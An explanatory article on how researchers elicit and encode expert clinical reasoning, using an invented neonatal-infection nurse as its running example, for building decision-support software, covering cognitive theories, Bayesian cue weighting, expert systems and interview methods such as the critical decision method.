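# Capturing expert clinical reasoning to build decision-support AI

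## How clinicians reach a diagnosis and how software has tried to copy them

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient. Some of it is simple, such as an alert that two drugs interact. More ambitious tools try to make judgments that would otherwise come from an experienced doctor or nurse, for example that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To build one, somebody has to find out what experienced clinicians know and write it in a form a computer can apply, which computer scientists call knowledge engineering.

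Software developers have been trying to copy clinical reasoning since the 1970s, and it is still about as hard to capture as it was then. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), an article on diagnostic error, explains that the steps go by quickly, clinicians rarely write them down, and the clinician doing the reasoning may be unaware of them.

In an invented example, a hospital wants a tool that tells staff in its newborn intensive care unit when to test a baby for infection. One nurse on the unit is very good at judging this. The nurse notices that a baby has pale skin and a fast pulse, and calls the doctor. The pale skin and the fast pulse are each a cue, a single observation that a clinician uses in a judgment. The nurse's habit of calling whenever a pale baby also has a fast pulse is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that gives a quick answer from a few cues but can be wrong. The hospital wants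 the tool to provide the nurse's judgment on nights when the nurse is off duty.

The questions the hospital should ask the nurse depend on how the nurse reaches a judgment. Psychologists have proposed several theories of this process. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry*, a review of them, lists three as the most prominent: hypothesis testing, illness scripts and dual-process theory. Each of the three would lead to different software.

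### Forming and testing hypotheses

In the early 1970s two research groups, at Michigan State University and McMaster University, watched experienced doctors and students interview people trained to play patients. According to Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, the Michigan group asked its subjects to think aloud as they worked, while the McMaster group showed each subject a videotape of the interview afterwards and asked what they had been thinking. Both groups saw that clinicians had several possible diagnoses in mind within a few minutes and spent the rest of the interview looking for findings that would rule them in or out. Arthur Elstein and colleagues at Michigan State published their account as a book in 1978, and the pattern became known as the hypothetico-deductive method.

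This description appeals to programmers because it already resembles an algorithm. One part of the program turns the first few cues into a short list of candidate diagnoses. Another stores the findings that each diagnosis predicts and prompts the user for them. A pale newborn might be infected, anaemic or merely cold, so the program would request a blood count and a temperature.

Both experts and students in the studies reasoned this way. The experts produced better hypotheses than the novices, but not more of them or sooner, and the quality of the early hypotheses strongly predicted whether the final diagnosis was right. A program that copies only the procedure therefore copies what students can already do. The expert's advantage lies in whatever brings the right disease to mind in the first place, and a recording of someone thinking aloud captures hypotheses only after the person has thought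 of them.

The same studies also found that a doctor's performance on one case was a poor predictor of the same doctor's performance on the next. Norman gives typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. Elstein named this content specificity. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, report that later work found it even between cases within one specialty. So there is probably no general diagnostic skill to extract. A nurse who is excellent at spotting infection may be ordinary at spotting heart defects, so a hospital that wants both skills would have to check the nurse's ability at each.

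### Illness scripts

Researchers then turned from the procedure clinicians follow to the knowledge they use. Their best-known proposal is that clinicians store diseases as illness scripts, organised descriptions of who tends to get a disease, what goes wrong in the body, and what symptoms and signs follow. In this view, clinicians diagnose by recognition. A few cues bring a script to mind, and the clinician checks whether the rest of it fits the patient.

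Bowen (2006), in *Educational Strategies to Promote Clinical Diagnostic Reasoning*, gives a script for gout. The predisposing conditions are being male, being 40 or older, drinking alcohol and taking diuretics. The fault is abnormal handling of uric acid, which forms crystals in a joint and inflames it. The consequences are sudden, recurrent pain in a single joint. Bowen then imagines two trainees seeing the same 54-year-old man, whose swollen knee woke him in the night and who has had two such attacks before. The novice reports knee pain and lists infection, rheumatoid arthritis and Lyme disease as possible causes. The more experienced trainee turns the story into abstract terms (abrupt, recurrent, one joint, well between attacks), names gout and explains why each alternative fits less well. Clinicians may translate "last night" into "abrupt onset" without noticing, and software that reads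 a patient's own words has to make the same translation.

A script is like a form with blanks to fill in, which makes it much easier to store in a computer than a stream of thought. But scripts differ from person to person, because each clinician builds them from the patients they happen to have seen. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* gives this as the reason experts often approach the same problem in different ways. A tool built from a single nurse's script will reflect that nurse's experience, including its gaps in diseases rarely seen on that unit.

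The other difficulty is that experts rely partly on memories of particular patients, not just descriptions of diseases. Norman reports an experiment in which trainee doctors read electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity. In one set of cases, half the trainees first saw a heart attack in a 55-year-old banker and half saw one in an 80-year-old woman. Later, all of them read an ambiguous tracing from another 55-year-old banker, whose real problem was a blocked electrical pathway in the heart. When the irrelevant personal details matched the earlier patient, accuracy fell from 46% to 23%. The trainees presumably would not have listed the patient's occupation among their reasons. Resemblance to an earlier patient can also help. In dermatology, it raised trainees' accuracy by about 40%.

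Norman concluded from thirty years of such work that experts hold many kinds of knowledge, and that no single kind explains their skill. Kidney specialists, for instance, turn to basic physiology when a case is very hard, although experts seldom mention it on ordinary cases. A knowledge base, the store of rules, trees, probabilities or facts that a decision-support tool applies, normally holds only one or two of these kinds of knowledge.

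### Fast and deliberate thinking

Dual-process theory divides thinking into a fast, automatic mode that works by association, usually called System 1, and a slow, conscious mode that follows rules, called System 2. These are ways of thinking and need not correspond to separate parts of the brain. The slow mode is not always better. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of the psychology, notes that fast thinking can be highly accurate with very little information.

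Dual-process theory largely combines the two older accounts, pattern recognition and hypothesis testing. Clinicians quickly recognise a possible diagnosis, then check it with slower reasoning. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, had already suggested that clinicians recognise easy cases and test hypotheses on hard ones, and that which cases are easy depends on the clinician. The two also appear together in studies of practice. In *Which Clinical Reasoning Models Are Used by Physiotherapists*, a 2026 review of physiotherapists and other allied health professionals, 16 of the 19 studies that reported pattern recognition also reported hypothesis testing.

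Researchers disagree mainly about what causes mistakes. One view is that shortcuts in the fast mode produce biases, which slowing down would catch. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, lean towards this view and attribute most diagnostic errors to time pressure, uncertainty and bias rather than missing knowledge. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, reject it. They argue that errors arise in both modes because clinicians fail to retrieve the right knowledge, and that the modes merely reflect which kind of knowledge the clinician has retrieved. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, interprets the evidence as showing that bias and gaps in knowledge contribute about equally.

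Software should make clinicians pause and reconsider if their errors come from haste, but if they lack knowledge, a pause achieves little and the software should supply the missing fact. Sánchez expects the most benefit from tools that improve access to knowledge and help clinicians tell competing diagnoses apart, but found no study that had tested this directly. An older experiment in Norman's review is tentative evidence for combining the two remedies. Students who diagnosed skin conditions by overall resemblance did as well as students who listed the features first, and a group that began with resemblance and then checked the features systematically did about 10% better.

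Fast thinking is also hard to capture in an interview because much of it draws on tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words. In *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026) interviewed four physicians, including a senior lung and intensive care specialist who often became worried about a patient before being able to say why. The worry came from subtle combinations of appearance, breathing effort and change over time. They also surveyed 39 physicians, who rated their reliance on intuition at 3.6 out of 5 and their reliance on explicit reasoning at 3.9. Respondents said their notes tend to record conclusions but leave out how they reached them. The survey was small and measured what doctors believe about their own thinking, and several of the researchers belong to a company that works on medical AI. Still, the findings agree with the older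 laboratory work, and they suggest that developers cannot rely on asking experts for their rules or extracting those rules from charts.

### What a cue is worth

While some researchers studied how clinicians think, others asked how far clinical judgment departs from the laws of probability. Most decision-support tools are now built and judged using the second group's vocabulary.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition who show a given cue or test positive. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who don't show the cue or who test negative. Calculating either requires a reference standard, which is the test, follow-up or expert panel used to decide who truly had the condition. In a trial that Sánchez cites, an automated system examined 900 people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, and reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.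 It caught about 87 in every 100 people with retinopathy and wrongly flagged about 9 in every 100 without it.

The likelihood ratio combines the two figures. It states how many times more often a cue appears in patients with the condition than in those without it:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

For the eye system, this ratio is 0.872 ÷ 0.093, or about 9.4. A cue with a ratio of 1 doesn't help with diagnosis, since it is equally common in sick and healthy people.

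The last ingredient is the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the patients being assessed, before anyone considers a cue. Bayes' rule joins the base rate to the evidence. In its usual form it gives the probability of infection once the cue has appeared:

P(infection given cue) = P(cue given infection) × P(infection) ÷ P(cue)

The same equation holds for "no infection". Dividing the equation for infection by this one cancels P(cue), which is hard to estimate, and leaves an equation in terms of odds that is easier to use. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not.

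odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

Here is the same method applied to the newborn unit, with invented numbers. Suppose 5% of the babies staff assess have an infection, and pale skin has a likelihood ratio of 5. The odds of infection before considering skin colour are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 5 gives 5 to 19. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, so a pale baby has a 5 ÷ 24, or about 21%, chance of infection.

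Counting babies gives the same answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 babies are infected and 950 are not. Pallor has a likelihood ratio of 5 if, for example, its sensitivity is 50% and its specificity is 90%. Then 25 infected babies and 95 uninfected ones look pale, so 25 of the 120 pale babies, or 21%, are infected.

So a cue that is five times as common in infected babies as in uninfected ones still leaves the odds at nearly four to one against infection. Whether 21% is enough to justify a blood test depends on the harm of testing and the harm of missing a case. The probability also depends heavily on the base rate where the tool is used. On a ward of healthier babies with a base rate of 1%, the same pale skin would raise the probability to only about 5%. When there are several cues, a tool should multiply their ratios only if the cues are independent among infected babies and also among uninfected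 ones. Pale skin and cold hands often have the same cause, so counting both in full would exaggerate the risk.

Bayes' rule is a standard for reasoning, and Elstein and Schwarz stress that it is not meant to describe how people reason. They thought that only a minority of clinicians used it day to day. They also list ways in which unaided judgment departs from it. People judge by resemblance and forget the base rate. They confuse the share of infected babies who look pale (50% here) with the share of pale babies who are infected (21%). They overestimate the likelihood of whatever is vivid in memory, and they tend to shift their opinion too little when new evidence comes in. Elstein and Schwarz say nobody has established how often these errors lead to a wrong diagnosis on a real ward, and they expect experts to be right most of the time. Experts may be excellent at identifying which cues to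 look at but poor at judging how much weight each deserves, so it makes sense for tool builders to take the weights from patient data where the data exist.

### From expert systems to language models

The first serious attempts to copy clinical experts instead relied on the expert for nearly everything. These expert systems kept a knowledge base separate from the inference engine, the program that applied the knowledge to a particular case. Two famous examples from the 1970s were MYCIN, which used if-then rules to advise on serious infections, and INTERNIST-1, which covered much of internal medicine. Because the knowledge was separate from the program, a doctor could read a rule and object to it, and the system could list the rules behind its advice.

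Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, led the laboratory that produced MYCIN's approach to expertise and did much to make knowledge engineering a recognised trade. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) identified its main problems as acquiring expert knowledge, representing it, and using it. Acquiring it proved to be the slow part, and this became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The psychologists had already found most of the reasons. Experts cannot state much of what they know, and they differ from one another. The best experts are also busy because so many people want to consult them. *Learning Linear Causal Models*, a chapter that traces the bottleneck to Feigenbaum's 1977 work, adds that some tasks have no human expert to interview.

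Enthusiasm for expert systems far exceeded their results. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) compared the "unrealistic expectations" around the field with the record of actual projects, and offered guidelines for choosing problems the technique could handle. The term "expert system" largely dropped out of use in the 1990s. Some took that as a sign of failure, while others pointed out that rule engines had become an ordinary component of business software.

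A programmer could also give an algorithm thousands of old records and let it find which measurements came before an infection, instead of interviewing the nurse about which babies worry her. Electronic health records made this practical on a large scale. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, then offered another way to capture clinical reasoning, because textbooks, journals and case reports contain much of what clinicians have managed to put into words. *Expert assessment of ChatGPT's ability to generate illness scripts*, a 2024 study, is an early example. Its premise was that no disease has a standard illness script and that writing one by hand takes a long time, so the researchers had a language model write the scripts and asked experts to judge them.

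### Where a tool gets its knowledge now

A team can still write the knowledge by hand from what experts tell them, learn it from records, or take it from a language model.

Handwritten knowledge is the easiest to inspect. If the newborn tool recommends a test because the baby is pale and has a fast pulse, a doctor can see that reasoning and disagree. Collecting the knowledge is the bottleneck. The interviews take months, and the resulting knowledge base contains only what the experts could put into words.

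Software that learns from patient records doesn't need clinicians to explain their reasoning, and it can pick up patterns that no clinician has noticed. But it learns whatever the records happen to contain, and Sokol and colleagues use childhood sepsis to show how far that can be from the truth. The current definition of the disease requires a suspected infection. In the data, "suspected" usually means that a doctor ordered a laboratory test for microbes, and doctors are known to order too many of these tests. A model trained on such records therefore learns in part to predict when doctors suspect an infection rather than when children have one, and it will reproduce the doctors' mistakes along with their skill. Sokol and colleagues also point out that a child who is getting worse and a child who is recovering can have identical measurements at one moment. A model given only those measurements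 will score both children the same, while a nurse who remembers the last hour would judge them differently.

A language model is by far the quickest source and can draft a script for neonatal infection in seconds, at almost no cost. But the draft is a blend of many texts with no identifiable clinician behind it, and its false statements can read as fluently as its true ones. The model also has limited access to what clinicians never wrote down, so tacit knowledge is as much a gap as it is in interviews.

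Most current tools mix these sources, and they probably can't avoid it. Even a model learned entirely from records depends on someone deciding which measurements to include and what counts as an infection. Sokol and colleagues report that building in medical knowledge tends to make learned models perform better and makes clinicians more willing to accept them. In the newborn unit, the nurse might name pale skin as a cue, the hospital's records might supply the 5% base rate and the likelihood ratio of 5, and a language model might search the night staff's notes for mentions of pallor. If the tool misses an infected baby, the fault could be in the nurse's choice of cue, the figures from the records, or the reading of the notes. The team can only find out which if it kept track of where each piece came from.

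## Choosing the clinicians and drawing out their reasoning

Before knowledge engineers can put the nurse's judgment into software, they have to draw it out through interviews, observation and set tasks. They call this step elicitation. Most of the methods they use in medicine belong to cognitive task analysis, a family of techniques for finding out how skilled people think while working. Before elicitation starts, the hospital has to decide which decision to study and whose reasoning to copy.

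### Choosing the decision

"Infection in newborns" is too broad a subject for an interview. The Children's Hospital Association, in *Unrecognized Neonatal Sepsis*, describes the signs as highly varied and nonspecific, and distinguishes two kinds of infection. Babies generally catch the early kind from the mother and fall ill within 72 hours of birth. The late kind appears between three and 28 days after birth, and its death rate has not improved. In the invented newborn example, the nurse's skill lies in noticing that a baby has changed since earlier in the shift. That skill is most useful with babies who have been on the unit for a while, so the interviewers would do well to start with late infection. They can then ask about a single decision, whether to call the doctor now and ask for an infection test.

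The decision should also be one that clinicians make for themselves. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how AI might help doctors treat sepsis, intensive care clinicians said they start antibiotics and fluids at the first suspicion because guidelines and hospital policy call for it. They doubted that extra information from software would change that. However, several experts said their colleagues would make different decisions about how much fluid to give. If a protocol already settles a decision, a tool needs only the protocol. Disagreement among experienced clinicians suggests there is some judgment to capture, but it could equally reflect habit, and interviews alone will not show which.

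Baxter's *Using cognitive task analysis to facilitate the integration of decision support systems* describes preparations for FLORENCE, an expert system to advise on ventilator settings for newborns with breathing trouble. The team studied how work was done on the unit before interviewing anyone about decisions, because staff may reject a system that does not fit local practice. On the invented unit, developers might learn from such a study that night nurses cannot order a blood test themselves, so the tool's advice would have to be good enough to justify waking a doctor.

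### Choosing the experts

Few clinicians have a score that shows how good they are, unlike chess players, whose ratings are based on wins and losses. Researchers who study experts at work mostly rely on colleagues' opinions to identify them, according to Kahneman and Klein (2009) in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Medical studies usually add a minimum length of service. Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support design*, required board certification, five years of full-time clinical work and peer recognition.

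Reputation and long service can both mislead when choosing clinicians. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition works. They agreed that whether to trust an expert's intuition depends on whether the environment is predictable and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its patterns. The expert's own confidence is not a reliable guide.

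The newborn nurse only partly passes this test. The nurse usually finds out whether a suspicion was right when the doctor orders a blood test, but if the nurse decides that a pale baby is fine and the baby recovers untested, nobody learns whether it had an infection. So the nurse may be very good at confirming suspicions and have little idea how many mild infections were missed. Before treating the nurse as the standard, the hospital could review the nurse's past calls and look for babies on the nurse's shifts whose infections somebody else caught later.

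Researchers have not agreed on how many experts to interview. They commonly stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews bring up no new themes, which can come early. *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition* (Assadi, Laussen and colleagues, 2022), a study of children's heart disease, reached it after interviews with five specialists and six emergency physicians. But themes are broad categories, such as "anticipating problems", so five interviews may cover them all and still miss a cue that a later interview would have revealed. All of those doctors also worked at one hospital, and people who trained together may overlook the same things.

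A better reason to use several experts is that each one leaves things out. In a review of 80 studies, *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022) report that experts describing a task may omit up to 70% of the steps and decisions needed to do it. The figure comes from research on teaching an emergency procedure for opening the airway. An observer can list the steps of such a procedure and count the ones an expert omits, but omissions are harder to notice when an expert explains the judgment that a baby looks ill, because no such list exists.

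### When experts and users think differently

Assadi and colleagues wanted to help emergency doctors treat children born with heart defects. These children often arrive with vomiting or trouble breathing, which may come from an ordinary childhood illness or from a failing heart. The researchers interviewed six heart specialists and seven paediatric emergency physicians for two hours each about a child they had treated, then sorted 1,087 remarks into eight kinds of thinking.

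The specialists began with the patient's heart. One said that hearing a patient's age and type of repair was enough to bring to mind the anatomy, its possible variations and the likely complications. They moved quickly to treatment and spent more effort on what might go wrong. Anticipating problems and making sense of the situation together made up 59% of their remarks. The emergency physicians worked from the symptoms, keeping pneumonia, sepsis and other explanations open while they collected results from a wide range of tests. Making sense of the situation and managing complexity together made up 55% of their remarks.

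Prompting emergency doctors to reason as the specialists do, starting from the child's anatomy, may not be enough, because the emergency physicians often could not find out what the anatomy was. One described searching, as the child got worse, through notes that used different names for the same defect. Another learned from the cardiologists that a surgical connection in the child's heart might have clotted, and had to ask what to do with that information. Assadi and colleagues also cite a Michigan survey about children with only one working pumping chamber, whose normal oxygen saturation is usually below 85%. Of the general emergency physicians, 52% were unsure what level to expect and another 18% gave a wrong one. A specialist might say only that the oxygen is "fine for this child", so a tool for emergency doctors would also have to state the expected range.

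These percentages are only a rough guide because they count remarks, which may not reflect the time spent on each kind of thinking or its importance, and every doctor chose a different case. Half of the specialists had worked in their specialty for less than five years, while five of the seven emergency physicians had worked in theirs for between five and 15 years. Inexperience alone doesn't explain why the emergency physicians searched more broadly. A child with a heart defect can still have pneumonia, and emergency physicians are responsible for finding it.

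The same problem would arise on the newborn unit. The expert nurse may judge a baby's colour by comparing it with how the baby looked yesterday, which a temporary night nurse who wasn't there can't do. Interviewing a few of the night staff as well would show which parts of the expert's method they can follow and which parts the tool has to do for them. In this case, the tool would have to store a record of the baby's earlier colour.

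### The critical decision method

The most common way to draw out this sort of judgment is the critical decision method, an interview about one difficult event that the expert lived through. Klein and two colleagues published it in 1989. It grew out of research on fire commanders, which found that they usually considered only one plan. They imagined how it would unfold and, if they saw no serious problem, carried it out. The interviewer therefore asks what the expert saw and did at each point, because asking someone who reasons this way which options they compared would invite them to make up a comparison.

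The interview lasts up to two hours and goes over the same event several times. Islam and colleagues describe four passes:

1. **Choosing the incident.** The expert recalls a hard case and tells it from beginning to end.
2. **Building a timeline.** The interviewer and the expert put the events in order and mark each moment when the expert made a decision or began to see the situation differently.
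3. **Deepening.** At each of those moments the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what it meant, what the expert was trying to achieve and where any gut feeling came from.
4. **Asking "what if".** The interviewer changes a detail and asks what the expert would have done. Islam and colleagues asked infection specialists how they would have responded to a different microbe.

Interviewers also ask what a less experienced person would have missed, which helps experts describe things they normally take for granted.

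The first step, choosing which cases to discuss, strongly affects the results. If nurses describe only the babies they were right about, every cue in the transcripts comes before an infection and looks like a warning sign. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, guarded against this in a study of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of premature babies. She asked each nurse for a case where the nurse's suspicion was correct, then one where it was wrong, and then one where the nurse had missed the early signs or attributed them to something else.

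"What if" questions help separate the cues that influenced the decision from those that were merely present. For example, an interviewer might ask whether the nurse would still have called if the baby had been pale but had a normal pulse. The answer is a prediction about the nurse's own behaviour, so it deserves less weight than a memory of what happened.

The method takes practice. In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, a doctoral thesis on three decades of this work, Militello (2026) notes that interviewers often have trouble getting the timeline straight before they turn to detailed questions, and can end up with a jumbled account. One of her simpler alternatives, the simulation interview, gives every expert the same ready-made incident to work through. She tested a set of such methods with psychology graduate students, who interviewed firefighters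 and naval technicians after a six-hour workshop. Reviewers judged the material the students obtained to be relevant and accurate. No clinicians took part in that test, and a ready-made incident cannot reveal a kind of case the team has never heard of.

### Coding what the expert said

A two-hour interview produces dozens of pages, and a programmer cannot use them as they stand. Researchers therefore code the transcript, which means that they label each passage with the kind of information it holds. Here is an invented fragment from an interview with the newborn nurse:

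> "She was pink when I came on. About an hour later I went past and she'd gone pale, and her pulse had crept up. I thought she might just be cold, so I took her temperature, and it was fine. Then I changed her and she didn't fuss, and she always fusses. So I rang the doctor. Someone new would have seen that the monitor wasn't alarming and left it till the next round."

A coder might label it like this:

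| The nurse's words | Code | What to ask next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "pink when I came on ... gone pale" | Cue: change in colour over an hour | How does this look in a baby with darker skin? |
| "her pulse had crept up" | Cue: rising pulse | From what rate to what rate? |
| "might just be cold ... it was fine" | Other explanation, checked and dropped | Would you have waited if she had been cold? |
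| "she didn't fuss, and she always fusses" | Cue: less active than usual for this baby | How could someone who had never met her tell? |
| "So I rang the doctor" | Decision | Would colour and pulse have been enough? |
| "Someone new would have ... left it" | Likely mistake by a novice | What can you see before the monitor alarms? |

The hospital's original heuristic was to call the doctor whenever a pale baby also had a fast pulse. In the coded fragment, the nurse also compared the baby's appearance with an hour earlier, ruled out cold as the cause, and noticed a third cue. A tool with only the original heuristic might call the doctor for babies who are just cold.

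Coding involves judgment, so researchers usually have two people label the same passages independently and then measure how well they agree. Simple percentages exaggerate the agreement, because two people labelling at random would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 passages contains a cue, and they agree on 90. If each coder says yes to half of the passages, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. If each says yes to only 10 passages, chance agreement rises to 82%, and the same 90 matches give a kappa of about 0.44. (These figures are invented too.)

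In Militello's 1995 study, two coders labelled a fifth of the material. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for cues and 0.82 for how worried the nurse was, but only 0.50 for what the nurse did. The last figure is worrying for a tool builder because the tool is supposed to recommend the nurse's action. Assadi and colleagues reached 0.84, but only after their coders had discussed their differences. In both studies, one person then coded the rest alone. Even a perfect kappa would show only that the coders read the transcript the same way, and the nurse's account could still be mistaken.

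### What the interviews have found

In the best-known medical use of the critical decision method, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. According to Kahneman and Klein, the nurses could not at first explain how they knew. The researchers took them through specific incidents and collected a range of cues and patterns. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Related work confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and led to a training programme for new staff.

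This is good evidence that interviews can recover knowledge that experts cannot readily put into words, but weaker evidence that each cue predicts infection. A cue missing from the textbooks could be a real sign of infection or a local belief. To find out which, someone has to count how often it appears in babies who turn out to be healthy.

For her study of bowel disease, Militello interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals. Fourteen had worked in newborn intensive care for at least five years, and their managers had nominated them as experts in assessing patients. The other five had one to three years on such units. The coders divided about 30 incidents from the interviews into 117 segments, each marking a shift in how the nurse saw the baby's condition.

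The nurses separated early signs of the disease from late ones, which nursing textbooks of the time often did not do. One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly, made the nurses mildly suspicious, and they started to look for more. Two or more of these, together with general signs of infection such as a change in colour, usually led them to tell a doctor or the nurse in charge. If they saw a late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, they called the doctor immediately.

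The number of times nurses mention a cue is not a reliable measure of its importance. In Militello's counts, nurses mentioned a swelling belly in 45% of the stretches at the second of four levels of concern, but in only 19% at the highest level. A swollen belly is still worrying when a baby is very ill, but presumably the nurses by then had more dramatic things to talk about.

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experts and the less experienced nurses. She suggested that two years of nursing may be enough to learn these strategies. The study could also have missed real differences because the second group had only five nurses. Another possibility is that the experts notice the signs sooner, which would be hard to detect from a retelling. For a hospital choosing whom to interview, a manager's nomination does not guarantee a different or better set of cues.

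Islam and colleagues interviewed 10 infectious disease experts, with an average of 18.5 years' experience, about a recent case that was hard to diagnose or treat. Cases became hard when the patient did not fit a familiar pattern, when information was missing or contradictory, and when the doctors felt social or emotional pressure. The experts often dealt with these cases by waiting. One said that 20 minutes of data on a feverish man with drug-resistant microbes was frightening, whereas three days of observation showed the same man relaxing and going out to smoke. The experts also simplified, planned ahead, asked colleagues and imagined how other doctors were thinking.

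It would be hard to turn most of this into rules. But the finding about waiting matters for design, because software that can only recommend an action will never reproduce the expert's decision to wait. The interviews covered only difficult cases, and the coders labelled only statements that added complexity or uncertainty, so the results provide little evidence about how the same doctors handle an ordinary infection.

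In the review by Swaby and colleagues, 36 of the 80 studies used the critical decision method and 30 used other cognitive task analysis interviews. Only four used think-aloud as their named method, although 10 collected some data that way. Swaby and colleagues excluded studies in simulated settings, where thinking aloud is easier to arrange, so the method is probably more common than these counts suggest. They did not assess the quality of the studies, so the counts do not show which methods work best. Only seven studies were done mainly to learn whether a support tool was needed.

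### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud session, the clinician says what they are thinking while working on a case. Gamborg, Mehlsen and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency*, used this method with seven first-year doctors treating older patients in a Danish emergency department. The doctors practised beforehand. During the session, the researcher reminded them to say what they were thinking and stopped them when they began to explain their reasons. After the doctor had left the patient, she asked for any thoughts that were unsuitable to say in front of the patient. An average of 16 days later, each doctor read the transcript and added reasons and anything else they had held back.

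The team then picked out the nouns to see which information the doctors had used, and labelled what they did with it. They sorted the labels into six steps: gathering information, forming a hypothesis, identifying cues, testing the hypothesis, confirming it and diagnosing. Most of these steps came from earlier research on hypothesis testing. Coders who start with such categories are likely to find hypothesis testing in the transcript, so the result is poor evidence that the doctors thought in that order. The team also merged the live recording with the later commentary. A tool builder would do better to keep them apart, because what doctors say at the bedside is better evidence of their reasoning than an explanation they give two weeks later.

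Written patient cases, called vignettes, are much easier to organise than real patients. In *Clinical decision support system for child and adolescent mental health services*, Clausen, Pant and colleagues (2026) had 68 Norwegian psychologists and psychiatrists think aloud over vignettes, both with and without a prototype tool for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The researchers analysed the spoken thoughts of the first 20 clinicians. Because many clinicians can read the same vignette, differences in their responses reflect the clinicians and not the patients.

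For the newborn nurse, though, a vignette has a serious drawback, because stating that the baby is pale removes the hardest part of the nurse's job, which is noticing it. Photographs or video would be better, and a real baby better still, but bedside sessions are slow, and the nurse might go through weeks of them before seeing a baby with an infection.

### Whether clinicians can report their own reasons

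All these methods depend on people's accounts of their own thinking, and psychologists have long doubted that these are accurate. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe what causes their judgments and instead offer a plausible explanation. In one of their experiments, shoppers choosing the best of several identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right. They gave reasons such as quality, and almost all denied that position had any influence.

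Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 that much depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can report the thoughts they currently have in mind, and doing so may slow their thinking without changing it much. But asking for reasons can change their thinking, because they have to work out an explanation. That is why Gamborg and colleagues stopped the doctors they studied from explaining themselves at the bedside.

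The reply is persuasive for deliberate reasoning, but it helps much less with recognition, where the answer may come without any intermediate thought to report. A nurse who sees at a glance that a baby is ill can truthfully say aloud "this baby looks ill", but the tool builder doesn't learn from this how the nurse recognized the illness.

Klein's side accepts Nisbett and Wilson's point. Kahneman and Klein write that researchers cannot expect people to explain their decisions accurately, but that the interviews provide a basis for inferring how the decisions came about. On this view, the nurse can report what was visible at three in the morning, and the researcher has to work out which parts mattered. In the stockings experiment, a good interviewer might have established that the chosen pair was on the right, though no shopper would have given that as the reason.

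But a clinician who knows how a case ended may remember it differently. If the baby turned out to have an infection, the nurse may recall the pallor as more striking than it seemed that night and forget signs that pointed away from infection. Militello's thesis cites research in which people retold their incidents the same way three and five months after the first interview. This suggests they had forgotten little in that time, but their first account may already have been distorted.

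Interviewers can reduce the effect of hindsight, though not eliminate it. They can establish the timeline first, then ask at each point only about what the nurse knew then. They can also compare the nurse's account with the pulse and temperature readings in the chart, which nobody has revised since. Asking about wrong hunches as well as right ones helps too, because hindsight then distorts different cases in different directions.

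### What the notes leave out

Even if clinicians' memories are unreliable, written records may not be a safer source, because much clinical reasoning is never written down. In a June 2026 survey, Yi and colleagues asked 39 physicians how much of their reasoning they consciously put into words and how much they record in their notes. Answers to the two questions averaged 3.21 on a five-point scale. A second score, which combined difficulty in expressing their reasoning with reliance on intuition, averaged 3.54.

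Both scores rest on the kind of self-report that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted, and nobody compared the notes with the reasoning behind them. Neither score is a percentage, so they don't show that about two-thirds of reasoning reaches the chart. The written answers are more useful to a tool builder because they list what the notes leave out: uncertainty, the context of a judgment, how the patient was changing, and the other diagnoses the physician considered.

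Notes drafted by AI may widen the gap between what is recorded and how clinicians reason. Physicians in the survey who used them rated how well the notes matched their own reasoning at 2.54 out of 5. On the newborn unit, a note might read "pale, doctor informed" but omit that the baby didn't fuss and that a normal temperature had ruled out cold as the cause.

### Checking the account

The cheapest way for the hospital to depend less on one nurse's story is to have a second interviewer go over the same incident with the nurse without reading the first transcript. If the third cue is missing from the second account, it may have come from the way the first interviewer asked. Assadi and colleagues also gave every participant a summary of the interview to correct. This catches misunderstandings, but a nurse is unlikely to correct a summary that repeats their own mistaken belief.

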